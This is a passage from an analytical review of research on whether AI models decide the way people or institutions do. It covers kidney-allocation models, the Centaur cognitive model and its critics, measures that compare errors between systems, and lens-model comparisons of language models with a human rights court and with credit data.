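In a simple follow-up test, P4 could be given pairs of parents who differ only in life expectancy and choose which one gets a kidney. The third rule, taken literally, means that P4 has no preference. Logistic regression predicts that P4 would choose the parent who would live longer, as long as it gives life decades any positive weight. A dozen such pairs could show which prediction is right, and P4 could also say whether they recognise the rule. Many people would at least use life expectancy to break a tie, so a result in favour of the two-stage model would be impressive.

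### Does following human steps cost accuracy?

Keswani and colleagues discuss the objection that AI which reasons like its user will always be less accurate than AI built by other methods, and that the loss is too great to justify the research. They see no reason in principle why process alignment must reduce accuracy, following Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones. They cite the kidney results as initial evidence that process alignment doesn't always reduce accuracy.

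The table supports this modest claim. The two-stage model did at least as well as every rival on the average participant, and better than the neural network in both studies. The small amount of data helps explain why it beat the network. In Study Two, the network has 231 adjustable numbers if it takes all five features of both patients as inputs, and the average participant provided about 231 training answers. With so little data, a flexible model can easily learn accidents of the sample. A restricted model is less prone to this, and if its restrictions are roughly true of the person, that benefit outweighs the loss of flexibility.

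A large enough network can imitate any rule in the two-stage class and many outside it. Given enough answers, it should eventually match the two-stage model, and overtake it wherever people compare patients directly. The restrictions didn't help for DM5. The kidney studies also used only four or five well-defined features, so they can't show what a model of someone who reads X-rays would lose through process alignment, because X-rays have no short list of features to edit.

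Rudin's argument also applies only in part. An engineer who wants an interpretable model can search all the readable ones for the most accurate, but process alignment requires the model that matches how the person decides, even if another readable model predicts better.

Whether following a physician's decision steps makes a model less accurate in principle depends on what the model is supposed to predict. If it predicts her own choices, only a mistaken account of how she decides can make it less accurate, because her process produces those choices. If it predicts an outcome, such as how long a transplanted kidney will last, copying her process also copies her errors, and a formula that ignores how she thinks may well do better, as Dawes found for clinical predictions. Keswani and colleagues' reply is therefore convincing for models that stand in for a person's judgment, but much less so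 for models that forecast outcomes.

They also consider the objection that fitting a model to one person takes too much data. They suggest starting with narrow tasks that involve few features, and asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. They think self-reports could eventually make process-aligned models more accurate than others. The kidney experiment doesn't test this, because Cousins and colleagues designed the model class from interviews with other people and fitted each participant's model only to her choices. A direct test would fit one model to a participant's choices alone and another to the same choices plus her stated rules, and compare how well they predict her answers to new questions.

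## Models that predict behaviour across many experiments

Cousins and colleagues fitted each of their models to one person's answers to one kind of question, and chose the decision steps in advance. Other researchers have trained large networks on the choices of thousands of people and let the networks find whatever patterns predict those choices. The best of these now predict behaviour in psychology experiments better than most specialist theories. Psychologists disagree about whether such a network also makes decisions the way people do.

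### Networks trained on gambles

The early work was on choices between gambles, such as 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. Neural networks need a lot of data to learn such choices because people answer inconsistently. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), David Bourgin and others therefore trained networks first on answers generated by a psychological theory, then on a small number of real human choices. These networks beat the best earlier predictions on two benchmark datasets. Bourgin and others also collected more than 240,000 human judgments on over 13,000 gambling problems. Training on the theory's answers first helped most when human data were scarce.

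A network trained this way learns the answers of a theory by Ido Erev and others, which assumes that people mentally sample a few possible outcomes. The network can reproduce those answers without sampling anything.

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and others used the large dataset to test theories. They kept the overall form of a theory, such as adding up each prize's utility weighted by its probability, and let a network learn the missing curves. They then relaxed the form step by step and checked whether predictions improved. Oh and Gobet (2026) report in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that a network trained on about 13,000 problems captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. The network recovered the S-shaped utility curve of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, without being given the curve. It also showed that the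 value people place on an outcome depends on the context. The two-stage kidney model can't represent that kind of dependence on the other option.

These comparisons provide some evidence about how people decide, because each network was built on a different assumption about that process. A high score from a single network would have been much less informative.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, extended the approach from gambles to 160 psychology experiments. They started with Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts covering 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript gives the instructions and then describes in plain English what the participant saw and which key they pressed. In one experiment people choose between slot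 machines. In another they watch a stream of letters and press a key when a letter matches the one two steps back.

Binz and colleagues built Centaur by leaving Llama's own parameters unchanged and training additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training raised the probability that the model gave to each key the participant pressed. The model's predictions for the rest of the text did not affect the training.

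They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. The score is the average of the logarithmic penalty described earlier, so lower is better. They also tested Centaur on experiments that weren't in Psych-101:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
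| Slot machines, three instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The scores mean that Centaur typically gave a new participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, while the specialist models gave it about 57%. Centaur predicted choices better than those models in all but one experiment.

The task with the new cover story is a standard planning test. In the Psych-101 version, participants travel by spaceship in search of treasure, and the new version replaces the spaceship with a magic carpet. In the slot-machine test, the specialist model did little better than guessing among three options, which scores 1.10. Centaur also did well on six other tests, including one on moral decision-making. The logic result is the hardest to interpret because the only comparison is with Llama. This comparison shows that the training helped, but not that Centaur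 predicts reasoning well.

The specialist models were at a disadvantage because they had to predict people they had not been fitted to. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person's early choices and test it on that person's later ones, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur also had to predict people it had not been fitted to, but it receives everything a participant has done so far and can adjust its predictions accordingly.

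Reactions to Centaur were divided. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told The New York Times (2025) that it was the first model to do all these tasks as a human subject would. Olivia Guest of Radboud University replied that prediction was "a red herring", because Centaur was not based on any theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would fit almost any data with some statistical regularity. Binz and colleagues describe a model that predicts behaviour as a first step towards a theory of cognition.

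### Removing and changing the instructions

If Centaur makes decisions the way participants do, its predictions should depend on what the participants were told and shown. Liu and Ding (2026) altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* In one condition, they deleted the instructions. In another, they deleted everything except the keys the participant had pressed. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, whatever came before or after.

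Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks when it had no instructions and when it was told to answer J. Given only the keys, it beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. But its predictions were significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it made some use of what they had removed.

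The order to output J is a weaker test than it looks, because the altered transcripts still contained the participant's real choices, many of which were presumably other keys. A psychologist who read an order to press J, and then saw the participant repeatedly press other keys, would predict more disobedience. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict people, so ignoring the order may have been the right prediction. Testing only the first choice, before anything contradicts the order, would be fairer.

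Oh and Gobet ran a broader version of the experiment on their own models, which they had trained on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur. They removed the text in stages across 27 experiments and measured how much of what the models had learned survived:

R = (ln k − penalty with altered text) / (ln k − penalty with full text)

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the penalty for guessing, which is 0.69 with two options. If a model's penalty is 0.49 with the full text and 0.52 without the instructions, R is about 0.85.

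When Oh and Gobet deleted the instructions, the average R was 0.84. They then kept the layout of each trial but replaced its content with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", and R fell to −0.12. R was −0.26 with only the choices and a minimal instruction. They attribute about 76% of the total loss to the content of what participants saw and the feedback they got. An earlier critique, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had found that past choices alone were enough for accurate predictions. Oh and Gobet found that this holds for the two sequential tasks the critique examined but not on average across their own 27 experiments.

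This is good evidence that such models use the content, although the 76% may be too high. A model that gave every option equal probability would have an R of 0, so a negative R means that the altered text made the models favour the wrong keys. Wording unlike anything in the training data could cause this, so some of the loss may come from the odd phrasing rather than the missing facts.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of past trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent. It did change them in a task where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer. The models therefore seem to use trial order when it is relevant to the task.

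But a model can still use the right facts in the wrong way, as Rule B does in the kidney example.

### Predicting a person and acting for one

In all these tests, the model predicts one choice at a time, and after each prediction it receives the participant's real choice. Namazova and colleagues show why this can make a model look better than it is. Suppose someone plays one of two slot machines for 55 of 100 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays the other for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, but if it is used to generate choices from its own previous ones, it never switches machines.

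Namazova and colleagues made Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. In a game where the better machine changed halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched at all. Llama adapted in a more human-like way, even though it predicted choices less accurately. Both models were compared with a simulated learner in this game, not with real people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where participants discover a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes, Centaur made many more errors than people. That test wasn't in its training data.

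Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, with better results. In a slot-machine game called the horizon task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that Centaur did not reproduce the game's main effect, which is that people explore more when they have more rounds left. Centaur could miss this effect and still earn about as much as people. The two findings about exploration are harder to reconcile, and measuring exploration the same way in both studies would help.

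This matters a great deal for delegation. While the physician decides, each of her choices corrects the model's predictions about her. Once the hospital delegates her decisions to the model, she stops adding to the record, and a model that relied on the latest choices would be relying on its own choices instead of hers.

### Memory for 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur against known human limits. They found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, which no person could do (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, *Science* news).

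Psych-101 includes a task in which people repeat lists of digits, so Centaur was trained on examples of human memory failing. But a person has to hold the digits in mind, whereas a language model receives the whole text again for every prediction and can copy from it. A model could therefore learn how often people fail on lists of ordinary length without having a memory limit of its own, and nothing would then make it fail on a list far longer than those in its training data.

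Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it. A statistical model based on that uncertainty explained 87% of the variation in nearly 4 million response times, compared with 77% for the specialist models. Both figures include variation the statistical model attributes to stable differences, such as some people being slower than others. Centaur can therefore track human speed within familiar experiments and still produce an impossible speed outside them.

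These results are the most direct evidence that Centaur works differently from people, because human limits come from how human memory and bodies work. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and others call Psych-101 a valuable resource for training and testing language models, but they object to treating Centaur as an explanation. They compare it to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one.

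### Replies and later models

Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that Liu and Ding had tested too few tasks to refute the Centaur programme but had done enough to "shift the burden of proof". Live Science asked the original Centaur authors about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response by publication.

Some of them have since introduced Psych-201, a larger collection with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). Training on Psych-101 improved Centaur's predictions of people's behaviour by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that weren't in its training data. This answers the worry that Centaur had only memorised familiar experiments, but not Bowers's objection, because the result is still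 about predicting choices.

Companies turn a raw language model into a chatbot by training it to follow instructions and reason correctly. The paper's main finding is that this training made models worse at predicting human choices in almost every direct comparison, and the gap was wider in newer models. Giving a model a participant's age, gender, nationality and questionnaire results hardly changed its predictions for that individual. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect to get a model of its physician by describing her to a chatbot.

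Eight of Oh and Gobet's smaller models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments. A copy of Centaur that Oh and Gobet trained themselves scored within the same range. On 18 new experiments, the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, a much wider spread that could not be predicted from their scores on the familiar experiments.

Oh and Gobet propose using these models to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given that people are inconsistent. They don't claim that any of the models explains how people choose. If a psychological theory scores much worse than these models, it is missing something predictable. A model's score only shows that the ceiling is at least that high, because another model might score higher.

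*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* gives an example of this use, from an experiment in which participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Given the data, DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, produced a rule in which people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if the products tie, follow the most reliable expert. The rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, in which people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A weighted average of the two parts of the rule scored 71.7, so a readable formula fitted about as well as Centaur, which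 has 70 billion parameters.

The formula is still a hypothesis about how people decide. People who switched between counting ratings and following the best expert might make much the same choices as people who averaged the two, and researchers might need process-tracing data to tell them apart. But Centaur, though opaque, helped researchers find the formula, which is a better use of its accuracy than treating that accuracy as proof of human-like thinking.

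### Comparing errors

Two decision-makers with the same accuracy may fail on different cases, and this gives some evidence about how they decide. Error consistency, a measure that Robert Geirhos and others proposed in 2020, counts how often two systems are both right or both wrong, and corrects for chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a radiologist and a model each read 100 X-rays and get 90 right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on about 82 images. Error consistency, which corrects for this chance agreement, is 1 if they fail on the same 10 images, 0.44 if they share five errors, and −0.11 if they share none. The model's accuracy against the true diagnosis is 90% in all three cases.

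Two systems that fail on the same images don't necessarily reason alike, because the images may simply be blurred. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, add that the kind of error matters. A system that mistakes bears for cats seems closer to human vision than one that mistakes bears for books, even if both fail on the same photographs. Their measure, misclassification agreement, is how often two systems give the same wrong answer on cases both get wrong, corrected for chance. Suppose two readers both misdiagnose the same 20 X-rays, and each wrongly answers "pneumonia" for 10 and "fracture" for 10. By chance, they would agree on 50%. If they give the same wrong answer on 16, misclassification agreement is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

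Xu and colleagues also offer a measure, class-level error similarity, that works without records of individual cases. It compares how often each system confuses one category with another, so researchers can calculate it from old summary tables. It can't show whether the two systems fail on the same cases.

None of these measures transfers easily to kidney allocation, because there is no ground truth about which patient should receive the kidney. A researcher could use the majority's choice instead, but then an unusual moral view would count as an error. Misclassification agreement would also be uninformative when the only options are two patients, because two decision-makers who are both wrong must have chosen the same patient.

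### Comparing confidence and internal representations

Comparing confidence can reveal differences that don't show up in choices. In the first kidney example, the linear model gave patient 1 a probability of 0.73, while the physician's own probability was 0.62, and this difference doesn't affect the accuracy score. Xu and colleagues compare the probabilities two systems give to every option, either on all cases or only on those both get wrong.

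A researcher can read a machine's probabilities directly but has to estimate a person's. Telling 0.62 from 0.73 with reasonable certainty would take about 75 independent answers from the physician to the same question, and the physician would soon remember her earlier answers. Asking her how sure she feels is quicker, but her stated confidence may not match how often she would choose each patient. Even if the machine's confidence matched hers perfectly, the two could be using different rules, because different calculations can give the same probability.

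Measures of representational similarity compare the internal activity of two systems given the same set of inputs. Centered kernel alignment, one common measure, checks whether inputs that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other. This activity is easy to record in machines, but recording it in people requires brain scans.

Xu and colleagues found that their error measures correlate well with such internal measures, misclassification agreement more strongly than class-level similarity. This could be useful because errors are much easier to record than brain activity. However, their image data include people's answers but not their brain activity, so the correlation comes from comparisons between machines. Two humans or two machines tended to make more similar errors than a human and a machine did.

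The Centaur researchers used brain scans from 94 people, who each made 300 choices in the planning task, and tried to predict the activity of each brain region from Centaur's internal activity at the same point in the task. Centaur did better than Llama at every layer they compared, and a conventional psychological model did considerably worse. In a second dataset, five people read 1,000 six-word sentences. Centaur's advantage over Llama there was very small (0.007 in correlation) and was significant only when the researchers pooled all the layers.

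In the planning task, Centaur's internal activity contains information related to brain activity, even though nobody had trained it on brain data. But the researchers fitted a regression for each person and brain region, which finds the combination of Centaur's many internal values that best predicts brain activity. Such a regression could predict well even if the brain and the model used the same information differently, such as whether the last choice was rewarded.

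An engineer can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing the corresponding internal activity and seeing if the choice changes. If altering what the network stores about patients' dependents never affects which patient it chooses, the network isn't using that information to decide. Researchers can rarely intervene so precisely in a physician's brain, but they can change the facts she is given and compare how strongly each fact affects her choices and the network's.

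## Comparing the decision weights of language models and institutions

Researchers can also study how an institution, such as a court or a bank, responds to facts. From its past decisions, they can estimate how strongly each fact affected the outcome. They can then give the same cases to a language model, estimate its decision weights in the same way, and compare the two sets of weights. This comparison doesn't require knowing which decisions were correct or how the institution or the model works internally.

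### The lens model

The method comes from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied how people judge things they can't observe directly. A doctor, for example, infers a disease from cues such as a fever or a test result. In Brunswik's lens model, the cues stand between a state of the world and a person's judgment, as a lens stands between an object and its image.

A cue's validity is how well it predicts the true state, and its utilisation is how strongly it moves the judgment. A useless symptom that a doctor relies on has low validity but high utilisation. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth reviewed many lens-model studies in 2008 and found that people systematically give cues weights that don't match the cues' validity.

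Researchers usually treat the judgment as a weighted sum of the cues:

J = β0 + β1C1 + β2C2 + β3C3 + …

The Cs are the cue values and the βs are their weights. The intercept, β0, is the judge's leaning before any cues are considered. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers use logistic regression, as in the kidney studies, but each row of data describes one case instead of a pair.

To make the weights comparable, researchers split a category such as type of housing into several yes-or-no columns, then put every column on a common scale. Otherwise, a weight per day of delay would look tiny beside a weight per year. Many researchers also add a ridge penalty, which pulls all the weights towards zero. This makes the regression less likely to give two overlapping cues large weights that cancel out, as happened with Hoffman's useless test score.

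A weighted sum often fits people's judgments well. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites research by Brehmer and others in which nonlinear patterns usually explained only a small part of the variation in judgments. Experienced judges still differed considerably in their weights and applied them inconsistently. But a nonlinear rule that explains little of the variation can still decide some cases, as the physician's threshold on dependents does.

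### Three cues and a cosine

Suppose a hospital's past decisions give a weight of 2 to life years gained, 1 to dependents and −2 to drinking. A language model decides the same cases, and the same regression gives it weights of 1, 2 and −2. The cosine similarity of the two lists is

cos θ = (h · m) / (‖h‖ ‖m‖)

where h is the hospital's list and m is the model's. The top of the fraction multiplies matching weights and adds the results: 2×1 + 1×2 + (−2)×(−2) = 8. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists. Each length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is √9 = 3 for both. The cosine is therefore 8/9, or 0.89.

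A cosine of 1 means that the weights are in the same proportions, and −1 means that they are exactly opposed. If the model counted drinking in a patient's favour, with a weight of +2, the top of the fraction would be 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the cosine would be 0 even though the model would still count life years and dependents in the right direction.

The cosine ignores the overall size of the weights, so a model with weights of 4, 2 and −4 would have a cosine of 1 with the hospital, even though its decisions would be less random than the hospital's. It also ignores the intercept, so a model that approves one patient in 20 and a model that approves most patients can both have a cosine of 1 with the hospital.

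If the cues are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the cosine equals the correlation between the two decision-makers' scores. (The earlier figure of 0.95, for weights of 2 and 1 against equal weights, is such a cosine.) If the scores also follow a bell curve and each decision-maker approves the higher-scoring half of the patients, a cosine of 0.89 means that they disagree about 15% of the patients. In this simple case, one can calculate the cosine from the rate of agreement. The separate weights are more informative because they show that the disagreement comes from the model valuing dependents more and life years less.

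Because the method uses only choices, a hospital that follows Rule A and a model that follows Rule C would have a cosine of 1.

### Ten models and the right to a fair trial

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used this method to compare language models with two institutions. They call a difference in cue weights "process misalignment". In 2003, Smith and others made a similar comparison between people and rules, comparing the weights implied by guidelines for treating depression with those in individual practitioners' prescribing.

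The first study covers 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights under Article 6, which guarantees a fair trial. The court found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no cues in nine groups, including delay, legal counsel, evidence and the integrity of the tribunal. Weller and Barkett estimated the court's weights from these cues, then asked ten models to decide each case from a structured profile.

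Without guidance, the models varied widely in how closely their decision weights matched the court's. GPT-5.4-mini had a cosine similarity of 0.844 with the court, Grok 4.1 Fast 0.842 and GPT-5.4 0.824. Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemma 4 and Minimax M2.7 were between 0.59 and 0.75. The other four were near or below zero, with Mistral Large at 0.083, DeepSeek-v3.2 at 0.062, Claude Haiku 4.5 at −0.057 and GPT-5.4-nano at −0.211. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted the order.

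In a second condition, the prompt described each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator, according to the court's weights. This raised the cosine for eight of the ten models, and the gain was statistically significant for three:

| Model | No guidance | Court's weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | 0.695 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | 0.625 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 | 0.768 |

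GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 each gained only 0.045, but they had little room to improve. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2 had plenty of room to improve, but neither made a significant gain.

In a third condition, Weller and Barkett showed each model how its own weights differed from the court's and told it to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.755, slightly more than it had gained from the court's weights. Grok 4.1 Fast, which had already matched the court well, lost 0.346 because of the feedback.

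Across all the conditions, models with higher cosines also agreed with the court's decisions more often. The correlation between cosine and accuracy was 0.85.

### How much of the court's reasoning do the weights capture?

Weller and Barkett used the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well the court's own weights predict its decisions. The AUC is the chance that the regression gives a higher score to a randomly chosen violation than to a randomly chosen case with no violation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The court's weights reach 0.714, so they score the wrong case higher in more than a quarter of such pairs. Much of what decided these cases is missing from the 45 cues or doesn't fit a weighted sum.

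A cosine of 0.844 therefore means that GPT-5.4-mini resembles the court in the behaviour that this regression captures. Weller and Barkett acknowledge this limit and call agreement on the modelled cues a proxy for equivalent decision processes. Lawyers would also expect the court to compare a delay with those in earlier cases, which a yes-or-no cue can't express.

The lens-model literature has a way to look for agreement beyond the weights. Ledyard Tucker put it in its usual form in 1964:

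r = G·R1·R2 + C·√(1 − R1²)·√(1 − R2²)

Here r is the correlation between two sets of judgments. R1 and R2 measure how well each set fits its own weighted sum, G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and C is the correlation between the parts of the judgments that the sums don't explain. Suppose R1 is 0.4 for a court, R2 is 0.8 for a model, and G is 0.9. The weighted sums then account for 0.29 of the correlation between the judgments. If the observed correlation is 0.5, C must be about 0.39, so the court and the model share something that the weighted sums don't capture. If the observed correlation is 0.29, the unexplained parts are uncorrelated, and the model matches only the linear part of the court's behaviour. The equation holds exactly for ordinary linear regression, so researchers would have to adapt it for yes-or-no decisions.

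The correlation of 0.85 between cosine and accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy here means agreement with the court, and the cosine comes from the same decisions. A model that decided every case as the court did would have a cosine of 1, because both regressions would use the same data. Some correlation was therefore likely, however the models reasoned. The 30 data points are also not independent, because each of the ten models contributed three. A better test would estimate the cosine on one kind of case, such as complaints about delay, and check whether it predicts accuracy on another.

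Small differences between cosines mean little. Two unrelated lists of 45 weights have a cosine between -0.3 and 0.3 roughly 95% of the time. The four lowest models all fall within that range, so their order may be due to chance. The gap between them and the top three is far too large to be due to chance.

The results give little sign that GPT-5.4-mini came first because it had coded the cues, which could have made the case profiles reflect its own criteria for a delay or a biased tribunal. It led Grok 4.1 Fast, another company's model, by only 0.002, and GPT-5.4-nano, from its own family, came last. The coding is a bigger concern for the court's weights, since every cosine depends on those weights. If GPT-5.4-mini often missed problems with evidence, the regression would underestimate how much weight the court gives to evidence. Lawyers could check this by coding a sample of the cases themselves.

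The more useful result is that the models changed after they received the court's weights. A hospital that knows roughly how its committee weighs the facts could put those weights in a prompt and check whether the model's decisions change to match. The check should use new cases, and Weller and Barkett propose a benchmark that would pair documented policies with held-out decisions.

### Credit decisions or repayments?

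The second study uses the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 20 cues, such as savings, housing, age and the length of the loan. Weller and Barkett asked five models to rate each customer as a good or bad risk. They evaluated the models on a balanced set of 300 good and 300 bad customers:

| Model | Cosine | Accuracy | Customers rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.057 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
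| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.033 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.246 | 44.2% | 50.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.043 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.025 | 52.5% | 5.5% |

A regression on the dataset's labels reached 71.5%. When the prompt included the regression's weights, every model's cosine similarity rose, but none exceeded 0.21. Weller and Barkett infer that the models resisted the policy of credit officers who may have discriminated against women, older applicants and foreign workers. They contrast this policy with the court's standards, which are public and stable.

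The labels don't support this reading, because they record how customers repaid their loans, not what the officers decided. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, defines the label as whether the customer complied with the credit contract. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) likewise explains that a "good" customer paid every instalment on time, while "bad" covers everything from late payment to default. A bank clerk had already judged all 1,000 people creditworthy. Every row is therefore an approved loan, so no regression on this data could recover the officers' weights. The mistake is easy to understand, because the version that Weller and Barkett cite, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, describes its subjects only as "good or bad credit risks".

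In Brunswik's terms, the first study compares a court's utilisation of cues with a model's. The second compares a model's utilisation with the validity of the cues, meaning how well they predicted repayment among people who had already received loans. A low cosine in the second study shows that the models were poor at forecasting repayment, but not whether they weigh facts as the bank's officers did. The contrast between the two studies therefore can't be evidence about legal and commercial norms.

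The estimated weights on protected attributes can't establish that officers discriminated, either. Foreign-worker status has a 0.13 share of the dataset's weights, about as much as some legitimate cues. But if officers turned down most foreign workers and lent only to those who seemed exceptionally reliable, the foreign workers in the data might repay better than other customers. The regression would then give foreign-worker status a favourable weight despite the officers' prejudice.

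The dataset has other problems that affect language models in particular. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* reports that the standard documentation attaches the wrong descriptions to several categories, and so falsely lists most of the customers as foreign workers. One code for marital status covers both women who are or have been married and single men, so nobody can recover a customer's sex. These errors don't affect a regression, which needs only the codes, but they can mislead a language model, which relies on the meaning of the words. If Weller and Barkett built their profiles from the standard descriptions, the models were judging profiles that didn't match the real customers. That could help explain why GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy was 44.2%, lower than guessing would probably produce on 600 cases.

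Since the models can't tell good customers from bad, their similar accuracies aren't surprising. On a balanced set, a model that picks customers at random will be right about half the time, whether it approves 5.5% of them or 68%. The bank's historical rate of good loans was well above the 70% that Weller and Barkett assume, because the dataset's compilers deliberately oversampled bad loans. After feedback comparing its approvals with that 70%, Grok 4.1 Fast rated 99.5% of customers as good.

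Two findings don't depend on what the labels mean. First, the models differed greatly in how lenient they were towards the same customers, which a bank would want to know before choosing one. Second, when the prompt contained the dataset's weights, the models adopted only some of them. On average, the share of their weight on the customer's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the share on loan duration rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The share on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models, including from 0.15 to 0.03 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

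Part of that fall occurs because a larger share for some cues leaves less for the rest, but this can't explain a fivefold drop. Weller and Barkett can't tell whether the models were avoiding discrimination or were unable to adopt an arbitrary policy. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether an AI should match a discriminatory policy at all.

### Steering a model towards an attribute

People can often say what they value even if they can't state their decision weights. Some researchers therefore describe a decision-maker by attributes, such as tolerance for risk, and instruct a language model to decide as someone with those attributes would.

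*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray et al., 2024) presents an early test of this, built from 62 medical triage scenarios. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios around six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Moral desert means favouring patients who have behaved well, such as someone injured while helping others. Each scenario's writer labelled its choices as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels.

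Hu and colleagues defined the attribute in the prompt and told the model to value it highly or not. They also sampled each model five times with the target prompt and five times with its opposite, then subtracted the opposite prompt's votes. This helps when both prompts tend to produce the same answer, since the shared votes cancel.

Without steering, Llama 2 13B picked the high-attribute choice 49.4% of the time and the low-attribute choice 50.6%. With prompting and voting, it matched 83.0% of high targets and 86.4% of low targets. Mistral 7B did nearly as well, but Falcon 7B matched fewer than half of either kind.

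*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same dataset. In one scenario, a car injures a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. An unsteered model chose to treat the thief first, but the same model chose the other person when prompted for high moral desert.

Across four language models, prompting raised average accuracy from about 50% to between 65.7% and 75.3%. The initial 50% is expected, because a model that ignores the target gives the same answer for high and low targets and is right for one of them. Two versions of Kaleido, a model that estimates which values an action supports or opposes, reached 80.7% and 82.6%. Both scored 100% on protocol focus, but that attribute has only three scenarios, each with a high and a low target, so a perfect score is six correct answers. Both scored 50% on fairness.

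Describing people by their demographics worked less well. When Ravichandran and colleagues gave models a survey respondent's region, education or income, average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points. The researchers steered the models towards one attribute at a time, but a real physician may value fairness, dislike risk and follow protocol all at once.

Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, compared a classical system with systems based on language models. The classical system stores past decisions and, for a new case, retrieves similar ones to find the option that best fits the target's risk tolerance. The language-model systems prompt GPT-4 or GPT-5 with a description of the target and use the same kind of voting as Hu and colleagues. The targets were three invented people with risk tolerances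 of 0, 0.5 and 1, each choosing among insurance plans in 1,000 test questions.

The classical system matched 89.2% of the choices, GPT-5 89.5% and GPT-4 89.2%. GPT-5's lead is about nine answers out of 3,000. The language models were nearly perfect for the two extreme targets but did worse for the moderate one, where the classical system did better. Mainali and colleagues suspect that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes. The classical system doesn't need a description because it takes risk tolerance as a number, such as 0.5.

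The paper defines decision-maker alignment as outputs that "reflect the reasoning processes of human decision-makers", but its score counts only matching choices. That is insufficient because looking up similar cases and prompting a language model are different processes, yet their overall scores in the paper are almost identical. There was also no human reasoning to compare against, because a neural network had generated the risk levels that determined the right answers.

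The triage tests share this limitation, and their labels were meant to be obvious. A model can choose the option that plainly rewards good behaviour without weighing what a patient deserves against how badly they are injured, as a medic would. Steering by attributes is a practical way to change which values a model's choices favour. Experiments with users are needed to find out whether people trust a system more because it shares their attributes.

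### Written reasoning and the decision behind it

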